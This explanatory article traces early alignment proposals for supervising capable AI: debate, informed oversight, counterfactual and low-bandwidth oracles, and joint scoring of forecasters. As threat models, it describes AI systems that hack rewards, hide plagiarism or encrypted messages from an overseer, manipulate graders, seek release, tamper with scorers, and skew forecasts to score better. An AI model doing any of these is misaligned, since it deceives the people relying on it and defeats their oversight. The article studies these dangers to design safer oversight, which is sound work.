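# How game-theoretic oversight proposals from early alignment research fared in machine learning practice

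## What problem were oversight games meant to solve?

Game-theoretic oversight proposals are schemes for supervising an AI that is better at some task than its supervisor. Each proposal sets out the rules of a game (who acts, who sees what, who is rewarded for which outcome), and its author argues that an AI playing to win would do what the supervisor wants. One scheme rewarded an AI only for answers that nobody read. Others rewarded a critic for finding flaws, or had two AIs debate in front of a judge. Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, published most of these schemes between about 2014 and 2020, before language models could play such games.

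### Training against a score

The schemes build on reinforcement learning, in which a system called the agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, based on how well they went. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent to take well-rewarded actions more often. Nobody has to know how to do the task, but an overseer has to score the attempts. The overseer can be a person, a team, a program or another AI.

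Three versions of this arrangement matter for modern language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's judgments of the model's outputs. Human time is expensive, so engineers usually train a second model to predict those judgments and let it score most of the outputs. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) takes the judgments from an AI model instead of people. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with a known number or running tests on code. RLVR works only where someone can write such a program, and nobody can write one that checks whether an essay is insightful or a business plan is wise.

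*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labeling an image. There are other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, that people cannot perform but can recognize when they are done well. For still harder tasks, a person can look at the output and not know whether it is good. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike expected RLHF to start failing on this last group, because AI progress makes harder tasks possible without making people better at evaluating them.

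The failure occurs because training raises the score by any available means, including producing outputs that merely look good when the overseer cannot tell them from good ones. This is called reward hacking, which means earning high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) gave the example of an agent that learns a video game from its score. If the agent finds a glitch that yields enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game the programmers cared about. They added that a more capable agent can be less likely to win in the intended sense because it is better at finding glitches.

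Human graders also have flaws that an AI can exploit. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, describes an AI that writes stories for a human to grade. A system much smarter than the grader might manipulate or coerce the grader into giving a bad story a high mark. A weaker system could plagiarize, so the problem can begin well before AI systems surpass people in general.

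### The informed oversight problem

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, later of OpenAI, named and formalized this difficulty as the informed oversight problem. An agent A receives an input x and produces an output y. An overseer B examines the output and estimates how good it is, and A receives this estimate, B(x, y), as its reward. Training does not directly use the true value, U(x, y). William Saunders wrote in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* that the aim is to modify this procedure so that the trained agent effectively maximizes U "to the best of A's ability."

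It helps to write the estimate as the true value plus an error:

B(x, y) = U(x, y) + e(x, y)

Training searches for the output with the largest total of true value, U, and B's error. If A cannot predict B's errors, its best strategy is to make U large. If A can predict them, a mediocre output that B greatly overrates beats an excellent output that B judges correctly. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), an encyclopedia entry by Jessica Taylor of MIRI, stated the condition for safety: B's estimate must be "efficient" relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict the direction of B's error. From A's perspective, maximizing B's estimate is then the same as maximizing the true value.

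An overseer does not meet the condition just by being clever, as Christiano's example of original art shows. Whether a painting is original depends on what the painter borrowed, which nobody can tell from the painting alone. If A looks up stored pictures while it paints, B can check which ones it opened. But if A memorized a picture during training, the memory is in A's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its behavior, and B has no log to check. Saunders used Christiano's version with a library, in which A must write an original critical analysis. A can copy from a single book it knows, but B would have to rule out every book in the library and has time to look at only a small fraction of them.

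Taylor and colleagues made the same point with the example of a plagiarized novel. Their imagined system is quite a bit less intelligent than a human by many measures, yet it can copy a novel and use a simple rewriting scheme to hide the copying from a text search. A person who knew which book to compare it with would spot the copying at once.

They also gave a harder example, which they admitted was less plausible. A system makes pictures of cats, and an overseer must ensure that it is not hiding messages in the lowest-order bits of the images, which ought to be random noise. The system encrypts its messages with a third party's public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can read them. The overseer then has no effective way to tell which pictures contain messages, even if it is more intelligent than the system.

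Taylor and colleagues distinguished this problem from "scalable oversight," a term that Dario Amodei and co-authors had used in 2016 for supervision when human feedback is expensive. The distinction has mostly disappeared, and scalable oversight now usually means any method for supervising AI systems on tasks that the overseer cannot reliably evaluate alone.

### Remedies with a single agent

The obvious remedy is to show B how A arrived at its output, but jessicat objected that B would then have to understand A's mental architecture. She wanted a solution that assumed very little about how A works inside. Christiano suggested that A submit a report with its output, such as a list of the books an essay draws on. Taylor and colleagues wanted that report to be informative even when A would lose its reward as a result, for example by admitting plagiarism. They did not know how to train A to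 do this, or what form of report would be open-ended enough to expose an offense nobody had thought of in advance.

Saunders tried deterrence instead, citing the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's 1789 argument that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain. Suppose copying gains A one point and B's spot checks catch it once in a thousand times. With a penalty of 2,000 points, A can expect to lose about one point by copying, so it does better to write something original. But to set the penalty, B has to know the probability of detection, and in realistic cases it doesn't. A's own uncertainty also distorts its choices. Saunders noted that an agent trying to avoid accidental plagiarism would write about an obscure blog post rather than Shakespeare, because it might echo one of the many books on Shakespeare by chance. It would do so even if the Shakespeare essay were more valuable. It would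 also favor actions whose faults, if any, would be hard to detect.

### Why a second agent looked promising

A reader's comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, the page that carried jessicat's entry, pointed toward a different kind of answer. Another of her examples was a Sudoku grid with many possible solutions, which A has only partly filled in. B can solve the puzzle but keeps finding other solutions, so it cannot tell whether A's entries fit any complete grid. The commenter noted that A can easily fix this by showing its full solution, and has an incentive to do so. In the cat picture example, a short proof can show that a picture is dirty but not that it is clean, and the agent that made the picture has no incentive to prove it dirty. Most real questions have arguments on both sides, so the commenter asked, "how do you elicit the negative arguments?"

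One way is to pay somebody else for them. Suppose that two AIs each write an essay, and each may tell the judge about copying in the other's. The judge cannot search the library but can compare two passages once someone puts them side by side. The writer of the preferred essay gets one point, the other loses one, and a tie gives both zero. If each writer can find the other's sources, the payoffs (Writer 1's first) look like this:

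| | Writer 2 is original | Writer 2 copies |
|---|---|---|
| **Writer 1 is original** | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| **Writer 1 copies** | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the only equilibrium here, both writers do original work, since a writer who switched to copying would drop from zero to minus one. Two copiers are not in equilibrium, because either could gain a point by switching to original work. The judge knows no more about the library than before, but the searching now falls to a player who is able to do it and has a reason to.

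The result depends on the signs in the table. If copied essays read better and neither writer can trace the other's sources, the copier wins, the plus and minus ones swap, and the only equilibrium has both writers copying. A game of this kind therefore works only if the rival can find the flaw and the judge can recognize it when shown. The rival might well find nothing in the cat-picture example, but both conditions look reasonable for the plagiarized novel, and the hope was that most tasks people care about are more like the novel.

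The approach also came with a training method that had recently had spectacular successes. In self-play, a model trains by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learned this way. Irving and colleagues pointed out that judging a single AlphaZero move in Go requires being roughly as strong as AlphaZero. But if another copy plays the best reply and the two continue to the end, even a novice can count the score and see who won. A human judge of essays lacks rules like Go's, which settle the score beyond dispute.

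Academic researchers developed assistance games as a cooperative alternative to games that set agents against each other. In an assistance game, a person and a machine work together to maximize the person's values, which the machine does not know at the start.

### Where the proposals appeared, and what their authors assumed

Few of these ideas began as conference papers. Christiano published on a personal blog. jessicat's entry was on Arbital, a website whose founders imagined it as a successor to Wikipedia. The project ended in 2017, and its public pages later moved to LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in alignment already wrote (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*). MIRI ran a more technical venue, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which opened to the public in March 2015 after several months of private use. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*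 (2015) lists early posts, including one by Benja Fallenstein on predictors that don't try to manipulate the people they inform. In October 2018 the LessWrong team replaced MIRI's forum with the AI Alignment Forum. Habryka (2018) explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that the new site imported the old posts and automatically copied every new one to LessWrong, so that newcomers could comment and researchers could promote the best contributions.

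The people writing in these places shared assumptions that would have looked odd in most machine learning papers of the time. They wanted methods that would keep working however capable the agent became. Taylor and colleagues considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. In their theoretical analysis, Irving and colleagues allowed the models arbitrary computing power and treated the supervision signal as the only limit. With agents like that, it is natural to study the equilibrium, meaning what perfect players would do. This leaves open whether an actual training run would get near the equilibrium, which Irving and colleagues listed as a separate hope.

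Experiments were rare. Saunders sketched one in *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, in which an agent tries to remove a sensitive fact from some data and an overseer tries to recover it. *AI safety via debate* reported a single small experiment, on images of handwritten digits. The goal was to hold debates in ordinary language, but the dialogue models available in 2018 were far too weak.

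## What became of the counterfactual oracle?

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Early alignment writers liked oracles because they looked easier to contain than systems that act for themselves. But people act on an oracle's answers. If a widely trusted oracle forecasts that a company will fail, investors sell, customers leave, and the company may well fail. A forecast that changes the outcome it predicts is called a performative prediction. An oracle rewarded for accuracy can get more reward by choosing self-fulfilling forecasts. A very capable one might get even more by giving an answer that persuades its readers to release it.

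Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed rewarding an oracle only when nobody reads its answer, so that it gains nothing by manipulating readers. *Three Oracle designs* (Armstrong, 2016) called this the "Counterfactually Unread Agent". *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) renamed it the counterfactual oracle and described the design in more detail.

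### The rules of the game

Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed the worst about the player. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would get it released, and release would bring the highest reward available. An ordinary reward-maximizing oracle would give that answer. Their protocol for a question about some measurable quantity F, say a stock price in three months, runs as follows:

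1. The oracle submits a number, o.
2. A random draw decides whether an erasure event, E, occurs. The probability is small, and the oracle cannot tell how the draw will fall.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only afterwards do people read o.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads o. An automated system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and pays the oracle according to how close it came.

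The reward is therefore

R = I_E S(F, o)

where I_E equals 1 if the erasure event occurs and 0 if it does not. S is a proper scoring rule, a reward for predictions whose expected value is highest when the predictor reports its true belief. A familiar one is the squared error with a minus sign, −(F − o)². Suppose the oracle considers prices of 40 and 60 equally likely. If it answers 50, it loses 100 points either way. If it answers 60, it loses nothing half the time and 400 points the other half, an average loss of 200. No answer does better than 50, the expected value of F, written E(F).

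Armstrong and O'Rourke also gave a recipe for making such rules. Take any smooth curve g that bends upward everywhere, and pay the oracle

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o)

The payment is the height, at F, of the line tangent to the curve at o, so the average payment is the line's height at E(F). Because the curve bends upward, the line lies below it everywhere except at the point of contact. The oracle therefore earns the most on average by choosing o = E(F).

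The oracle's expected reward is the probability of erasure times its average score when erasure happens. The oracle cannot change the probability, so only the average score matters. Nobody reads an erased answer, so that answer has no effect on F. The best answer is therefore E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the prediction. A message that would persuade a reader to release the oracle earns nothing, because the reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads it.

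The scheme depends on an automated scorer that the oracle cannot corrupt, and it limits which questions people can ask. They can ask whether a medical treatment works only if they will test the treatment when the oracle's answer is erased. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, since the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The scheme is also of little use for work such as essays, which no program can grade.

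Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a short list that its designers consider safe, at the extreme just yes or no. The reward can then depend on what happens after people act on the answer, and even on their opinion of the result. For example, research funders could back both the project the oracle chooses and a random one, then reward the oracle by how much better its choice did. The short list limits the harm an answer can do, but self-fulfilling prophecies remain possible, so Armstrong and O'Rourke advised against questions where naming an option is enough to make it likely. Splitting a long answer among several such oracles can also bring back the original danger, unless people can check and reward each part before asking for the next. If 5 bits is the longest safe message, two oracles giving 5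 bits each can together produce any of 1,024 messages, some of them perhaps dangerous.

### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke ran one experiment, in which a counterfactual oracle forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company i earns 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If people see it, the company earns 0.7 × (26 − i) plus 0.6 times the forecast.

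The trained oracle predicts 6 for the company that would earn 6 if no prediction were released. Once the prediction is released, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The oracle was rewarded for predicting profit without a release, so its answer is correct for that case, but as a forecast of the actual profit it is 1.8 too low.

A predictor trained on the outcomes that follow its published forecasts would behave differently. After an outcome of 7.8, it would raise its forecast to match, which would lift the profit to 8.88, and so on. The forecast and outcome converge where x = 4.2 + 0.6x, at x = 10.5. The predictor's forecasts are then perfectly accurate, and the company earns 75% more than it would have without a published forecast. Ordinary error correction is enough to produce this result, without any scheming by the predictor.

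The oracle in the experiment was a multilayer perceptron, a very basic neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its input identified the company, and it learned only from erased episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted its mean squared error against the number of those episodes. The error fell to zero in erased episodes but not in public ones. It cannot reach zero in public episodes under these rules, because even a perfectly trained oracle is off by 30% of each company's silent profit. This gives a mean squared error of about 19 if people ask about all the companies equally often. The experiment illustrates what the oracle's answers mean, but it is not evidence that the oracle is safe, because a network this simple could not have planned an escape under any reward scheme.

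### Erasure as random labeling

Christiano reached a similar design by starting from the problem of human supervision. A system that trades assets, for example, makes far too many decisions for a person to check. Under his proposal, it flips a heavily biased coin before each decision. If the coin lands heads, perhaps once in 100,000 decisions, the system consults a person. Otherwise it predicts what the person would have said and acts on that prediction. Christiano called this having a human in the counterfactual loop, or counterfactual oversight. The person can think for a long time about these few cases because the rest of the system does not have to wait.

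Christiano argued in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that counterfactual oversight is close to ordinary engineering practice and seems strange mostly because of how it is presented. Engineers normally collect examples, label them with the right answers, train a system and deploy it. The system can then fail because the world changes, or because it has learned accidental patterns in the examples that do not hold elsewhere. The usual remedies are to keep labeling after deployment and to make the training examples as similar as possible to the live cases. Taken to the limit, this means labeling a random subset of the live cases, which is what counterfactual oversight does. Its only addition is to make the random choice after the system has made its decision. If the system cannot predict that choice, the cases it trains on cannot differ noticeably from the other live cases, so good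 behavior in training carries over to use.

Christiano thought this was overkill for most purposes and would have been surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random number generator to pick their training data. He valued it as a check on the extreme case. Before working it out, he had expected that human feedback could only give sophisticated AI systems hints about correct behavior, not define it. But the guarantee offers little protection against rare disasters. If a system makes one disastrous decision in ten million and people label one decision in 100,000, the disaster will almost certainly happen before anyone labels a case like it.

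Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent contributor to the alignment forums, noticed that Armstrong's scheme and Christiano's were hard to connect because the names differed. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, translated them into the language of machine learning. The translation has four parts:

- Training is supervised. The system learns from the distance between its output and a correct answer, the label, which leaves less room for reward hacking than reinforcement learning does.
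- The process that produces the labels is independent of the system. Its output stays in a protected store until scoring time, though people may look at the question.
- Learning continues during deployment, so that the system can adjust when conditions change.
- An unpredictable random draw selects the training episodes. "Erasure" just means that the draw has selected the current one.

Wei Dai also thought it "wrong or misleading" of Armstrong and O'Rourke to call their designs safe and useful, and listed remaining dangers. A system built with current techniques might behave very badly while adjusting to a change. It might conclude that it is in a simulation whose operators will alter its training signal, and shape its answers to suit them. It might do the same for a hostile government or AI that it predicts will seize control of its reward. If it can predict a person only approximately,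 it might instead predict a humanlike agent with values no human has. And training might produce a model that pursues something other than accuracy in the current episode. The worries about simulators and hostile governments apply only to a system that reasons about who controls its reward, but any learning system can fail during a sudden change or learn the wrong objective.

### What people wanted to ask

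In a forum post called *Contest* in the summer of 2019, Armstrong offered prizes for safe and useful questions to put to either kind of oracle. He set aside $350 for the best question for each design and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. His own example was a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funder commits to picking two teams at random if an erasure occurs, funding both for a year and comparing the results. The oracle has to predict which team would outperform the others most consistently.

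Many entrants proposed having the oracle predict work that people would otherwise have done. One wanted it to predict the posts that would rank highest on the AI Alignment Forum in some future period, with a machine learning model measuring how closely the predicted posts matched the real ones. If this worked, researchers could read their own future results early. Another entrant proposed asking the oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next, then having a machine carry out the recommendation. The entry was titled "Superintelligent Agents," which fits because connecting an oracle's answers to machinery makes it an agent.

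Armstrong announced the winners in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020). Wei Dai won the counterfactual prize for ideas about speeding up difficult human work. He also shared the low-bandwidth prize for a proposal to predict crime. The other winner, a user called William_S, suggested having the oracle critique plans. Evan Hubinger received $50 for a way to use the counterfactual oracle for iterated amplification, Christiano's plan for training an AI to imitate a person whom the AI is helping. When an erasure hides the oracle's answer, a person answers the question and may consult the oracle on subquestions. A program then scores the oracle by how close its answer was to the person's. Christiano received $50 for criticizing the idea. Hubinger wrote that it did not guarantee what the trained model would pursue.

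### Answers about a world in which nobody read them

Armstrong warned contestants that a counterfactual oracle's answer "might not even mean anything real to us," since it describes a world we do not live in. But sometimes the questioner wants to know about that world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions. They need to know how many people will die if nobody hears the warning, so that they can try to prevent those deaths.

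The design is less suitable when the outcome depends on what the questioner comes to believe. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objected that the answer assumes nobody will read it, so once someone does, it "describes the wrong world." In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the reply. If the oracle announces 10%, the chance becomes 10%, and the same is true of 80% and 90%. A counterfactual oracle reports the chance of success if nobody sees its answer, which no longer applies once the investors read it. An oracle that takes its own influence into account has to pick one of the self-fulfilling numbers, and its choice determines the startup's chance of success.

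Heitzig's alternative is for the oracle to report a set of values, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion. The oracle must report the smallest set that exactly matches the outcomes readers could bring about by acting on the whole set, any part of it, or no answer at all. When the outcome is a single number, and under certain assumptions about how readers react, this yields a range from the value under silence to the self-fulfilling value that readers would reach by asking repeatedly. For the company that earns 6 under silence, the range is 6 to 10.5. The result is accurate but can be lopsided or vague. In Heitzig's worked version of the startup example, where silence gives a 40% chance of success, the smallest set includes 10% but neither 80% nor 90%. A variant that treats all the self-fulfilling values alike reports everything from 10% to 90%, a range too wide to be of much use to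 the founder.

### Several oracles at once

Armstrong and O'Rourke could tell one user not to consult a second oracle after an erasure, but they had no way to stop someone else from running one. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes (2023) imagined OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which nobody reads its answer but people still read the other oracle's.

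Suppose that, under the profit rule from the 2017 experiment, a company would earn 6 if no forecast were published, and the market reacts in the same way to either oracle's forecast. If the second oracle publishes the number y, the first oracle's best answer is 4.2 + 0.6y. Likewise, the second oracle's best answer is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the first one's number. Both conditions hold only when each oracle forecasts 10.5. The oracles therefore arrive at the self-confirming figure that erasure was meant to rule out, even though each follows the erasure rules perfectly.

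The same problem can arise within a single company. Rubi and Johannes expected that after an erasure, staff would ask the question again in different words, and the second reply would reveal the hidden answer. A commenter on Wei Dai's post suggested that separate groups would have to share one random draw, so that an erasure hides all their answers together. That might work for a few cooperating companies. Rubi and Johannes concluded that only a counterfactual world in which oracles do not and cannot exist would fully solve the problem. Nobody knows how to train for that, because no real episode takes place in such a world. Forecasts of such a world would also be of limited use, because it might still produce good alignment research but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI.

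### Messages from a hostile future

An entrant called cousin_it won $150 in the contest for an objection in which the oracle is asked to predict a message. The oracle's user promises that if the oracle stays silent, he will watch events for a week and then write the most useful note he can to his past self. The oracle predicts the note, and he reads it a week early. But if a hostile AI takes over during a week when the oracle is silent, it can write the note instead. An accurate oracle would predict that note, so the user would receive instructions from an AI that does not exist yet, perhaps for building it sooner. If another oracle started a few days earlier and its forecasting period overlaps, the message can travel further back through that one.

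The discussion produced a partial fix. After an erasure, people would stop using oracles for the length of the period the erased forecast covered, and "erasure insurance" would compensate the customers, which would cost little because erasures are rare. This breaks the chain, as cousin_it agreed, but a message can still jump back a single step. Another commenter pointed out that the hostile AI would have to sacrifice something in its own world to gain power in a different one, where no erasure occurred, and that it might not reason that way.

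The scenario requires a lot to go wrong within one forecasting period. Someone raised a more ordinary version against the plan to predict forum posts, pointing out that those posts might include some that another AI would have written to manipulate readers. Erasure removes the oracle's own incentive to manipulate, but if the oracle accurately predicts a manipulative post, its prediction will contain the same manipulation. The suggested remedy was to predict a private forum used only by a safety team.

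### Whether training produces such an oracle

The objections so far apply even if the oracle maximizes the reward that Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote down. Wei Dai's last worry was that training might not produce such an oracle. Researchers call this the inner alignment problem. A trained model can score well throughout training while pursuing a different objective from the one its designers used.

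In a comment on Wei Dai's post, the alignment researcher Alex Turner questioned the secure scorer, because it is a physical machine and a system that seeks a good score has a reason to tamper with it. Wei Dai first replied that a stored output, an independent label and a simple measure of distance leave little to attack. He then saw a more basic problem, that training cannot distinguish a model that minimizes its actual error from one that minimizes the number the scorer displays, since the two behave identically until there is a chance to tamper. Even the first model could reduce its error by changing the label. The designers need a model that minimizes its error while ignoring any influence it has on the label, which Wei Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent."

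A related argument concerned models that sacrifice accuracy now to make later episodes easier. A commenter named Ofer described a learning rule that scrambles the whole model after every failure and leaves it alone after every success. Over a long enough run, the model that survives is one that arranges to succeed in all future episodes, even though each update depends only on the current episode. Wei Dai answered that gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model toward lower error in the current episode and so pushes against such sacrifices. Ofer accepted this for gradient descent but thought the argument might still hold for evolutionary algorithms. Hubinger was less reassured, because models with longer-term goals might be easier for training to find.

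Rubi and Johannes called the desired property consequence-blindness, meaning that the oracle chooses its prediction without considering the prediction's effects. They considered this property unlikely to arise by default. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses training a model to follow a decision theory that ignores such effects, but concludes that controlling which decision theory a model learns "seems extremely difficult."

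Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most elaborate reply in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They describe a predictor whose training never rewards it for the effects of its deployed answers. They argue that causing serious harm would take many coordinated false predictions, and that training is unlikely to hit on such a pattern by chance without a signal pointing toward it. They prove that the probability of obtaining a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, counted before training favors some over others, and the factor by which training can increase that share. The theorem is reassuring only to the extent that these numbers are small, which Bengio and colleagues support with plausibility arguments, not measurements on a trained system. Hubinger's worry still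 applies to the second number, because the factor could be large if models with longer-term aims are easier to find.

### What survives in practice

Some later work explicitly builds on the counterfactual oracle. Tom Everitt and colleagues modeled it with causal diagrams. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), a coin flip puts the system in "read mode," where people see the answer and the reward is always zero, or "reward mode," where nobody sees the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows that this design removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies, because no path in the diagram leads from the actual world to the reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* erases the answer only in the model that the AI plans with, so real users can always see it.

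Bengio's program is the most recent branch. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which introduced his proposed "Scientist AI," suggests asking what would happen if the system's output were deleted, and cites Armstrong and O'Rourke. The 2026 paper, which credits a related idea from a 2017 paper on AI containment by James Babcock and others, keeps the principle that an answer's effects must not feed back into the reward, but drops the random draw. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and observations made after deployment can enter only a later training run, as further facts about the world.

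Other common practices only resemble the old proposals. Christiano presented continued labeling during deployment as something engineers already did, so a company that sends a random sample of its model's answers to human reviewers need not have taken the idea from him or Armstrong. Such a company also breaks Wei Dai's rule of independent labels if its reviewers read an answer before they score it. RLHF breaks the rule by design because its reward is a reader's reaction to the answer. Bengio and colleagues object to RLHF because it rewards outputs for "their downstream effects on evaluator preferences." RLVR looks more like erasure because no person has to read the answer, but there is no self-fulfilling prophecy to prevent in mathematics problems, since publishing a guess doesn't change the solution.

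Erasure did not become a standard training method, partly because its large drawbacks are worth accepting only when answers change outcomes. Rubi and Johannes described the training as expensive and slow, and as wasting opportunities to learn. If one answer in a hundred is erased, 1,000 training examples require 100,000 questions. The 1,000 erased answers never reach the people who asked, and the system can learn from each one only after the predicted events have played out. Later researchers looked for ways to let people read every prediction, including zero-sum scoring of competing predictors.

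## What became of games between competing predictors?

People usually ask for a forecast to help them make a decision, which it cannot do if nobody reads it. But when people act on forecasts, rewarding a forecaster for accuracy rewards it both for understanding the world and for making the world easier to predict. Work on competing predictors tries to reward only the understanding.

In 2020, machine learning researchers began calling forecasts that change what they predict "performative", a word borrowed from philosophers of language. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the effect as a shift in the data. For example, a bank's credit model can stop working because customers rearrange their finances to suit it. Much of this research looks for models that stay accurate after the shift. Alignment researchers worried more about what a capable forecaster could gain by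 causing the shift.

### What a forecaster gains by steering

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) models a forecaster who reports a probability p for an event, which then happens with probability f(p). The forecast is honest if p = f(p), meaning that p is a fixed point of f. One of the paper's examples is a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. In a simplified version, readers' reactions make the true chance of a run 30% plus half the forecast. The only honest forecast is 60%, with an expected squared error of 0.24. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the chance rises to 80% and the expected error falls to 0.20. The AI therefore gets a better score by overstating the risk by 20 points, and its forecast makes the bank more likely to fail.

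Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the probabilities it produces. In their simulations of 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, which is large enough to mislead someone making a decision.

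When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a better scoring rule can make the error as small as anyone likes. But this makes the stakes very uneven, so that the penalty for a mistake near 2/3 might be vastly larger than for the same mistake near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and added audits to the model in search of rules that deter it.

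Another remedy is to train the forecaster as if its forecasts had no effect, then retrain it on whatever happened. This process would bring the forecast for the fictional company in the 2017 oracle experiment to 10.5. When the process settles, it settles on an honest forecast, and the starting point determines which one. This stops the forecaster from picking the future that scores best, but doesn't select the future that is best for the user.

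### Forecasts for each possible action

A forecast changes events through how people respond to it, so one can ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses an epidemic as an example. If officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast is bad, a forecast of many cases leads to few, and a forecast of few leads to many. No single forecast is correct, but a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the officials do.

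Conditional forecasts create a new opening for dishonesty, because people take only one action and never test the forecasts for the others. Suppose a company is choosing between two projects:

| | Chance of success | Value of success | Expected value | Expected squared error if honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Project A** | 0.5 | $10 million | $5 million | 0.25 |
| **Project B** | 0.9 | $4 million | $3.6 million | 0.09 |

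The company should choose A, but a forecaster paid for accuracy would prefer B, which is easier to predict. If the forecaster reports that A has a 0.3 chance of success, A appears to be worth only $3 million and the company picks B. This lowers the forecaster's expected error from 0.25 to 0.09. The company never tries A, so nobody discovers the lie.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. With one forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike lets the user always take the action they like best. Later researchers found ways around the result, each with a serious drawback. The user can choose at random among all the actions, but must then occasionally take terrible ones. The user can instead reward the forecaster for outcomes the user likes, in proportion to how much, but this requires writing down the user's values, and that difficulty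 is a large part of the alignment problem.

### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Rubi Hudson, a co-author of *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, proposed using a second forecaster. In the scheme that Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes, each forecaster receives its own accuracy score minus its rival's. To see what this does, split a forecaster's expected squared error into two parts. If the true chance of success is q and the forecaster says p, the expected error is

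q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second how far off the forecaster is. Forecaster 1's expected payoff is forecaster 2's error minus its own:

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

Neither forecaster gains by moving the company from A to B, because the move makes both more accurate by the same amount. Hudson pointed out in a forum reply that sabotage that makes the world less predictable also cancels out, because it hurts both equally.

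Subtraction alone does not stop the two forecasters from telling the same lie. If both say that A has a 0.3 chance, the company picks B and both score zero, just as they would if both were honest. Hudson therefore added a decision rule, under which the company considers only the most favorable forecast for each action. If one forecaster then honestly reports 0.5 for A, the company switches to A, and the honest forecaster earns (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04 at the other's expense. Exaggeration also fails, because if inflated forecasts lead the company to take a bad action, a forecaster who told the truth about that action wins.

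Hudson's main theorem covers two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities. Honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the user takes their preferred action and receives honest forecasts about it. The forecasters gain nothing by either lying or being honest about the other actions. A converse theorem shows that any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this must be zero-sum. Hudson concluded that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

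In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without the care and 20% of the time with it. A single forecaster asked for one number scores best by saying exactly 70%, which is just low enough that the hospital withholds the care. If asked for two numbers, the risk without the care and the risk with it, the forecaster scores best by claiming that the care would raise the risk. Under Hudson's rules, a forecaster's best answers are 90% and 20%, and the patients get the care.

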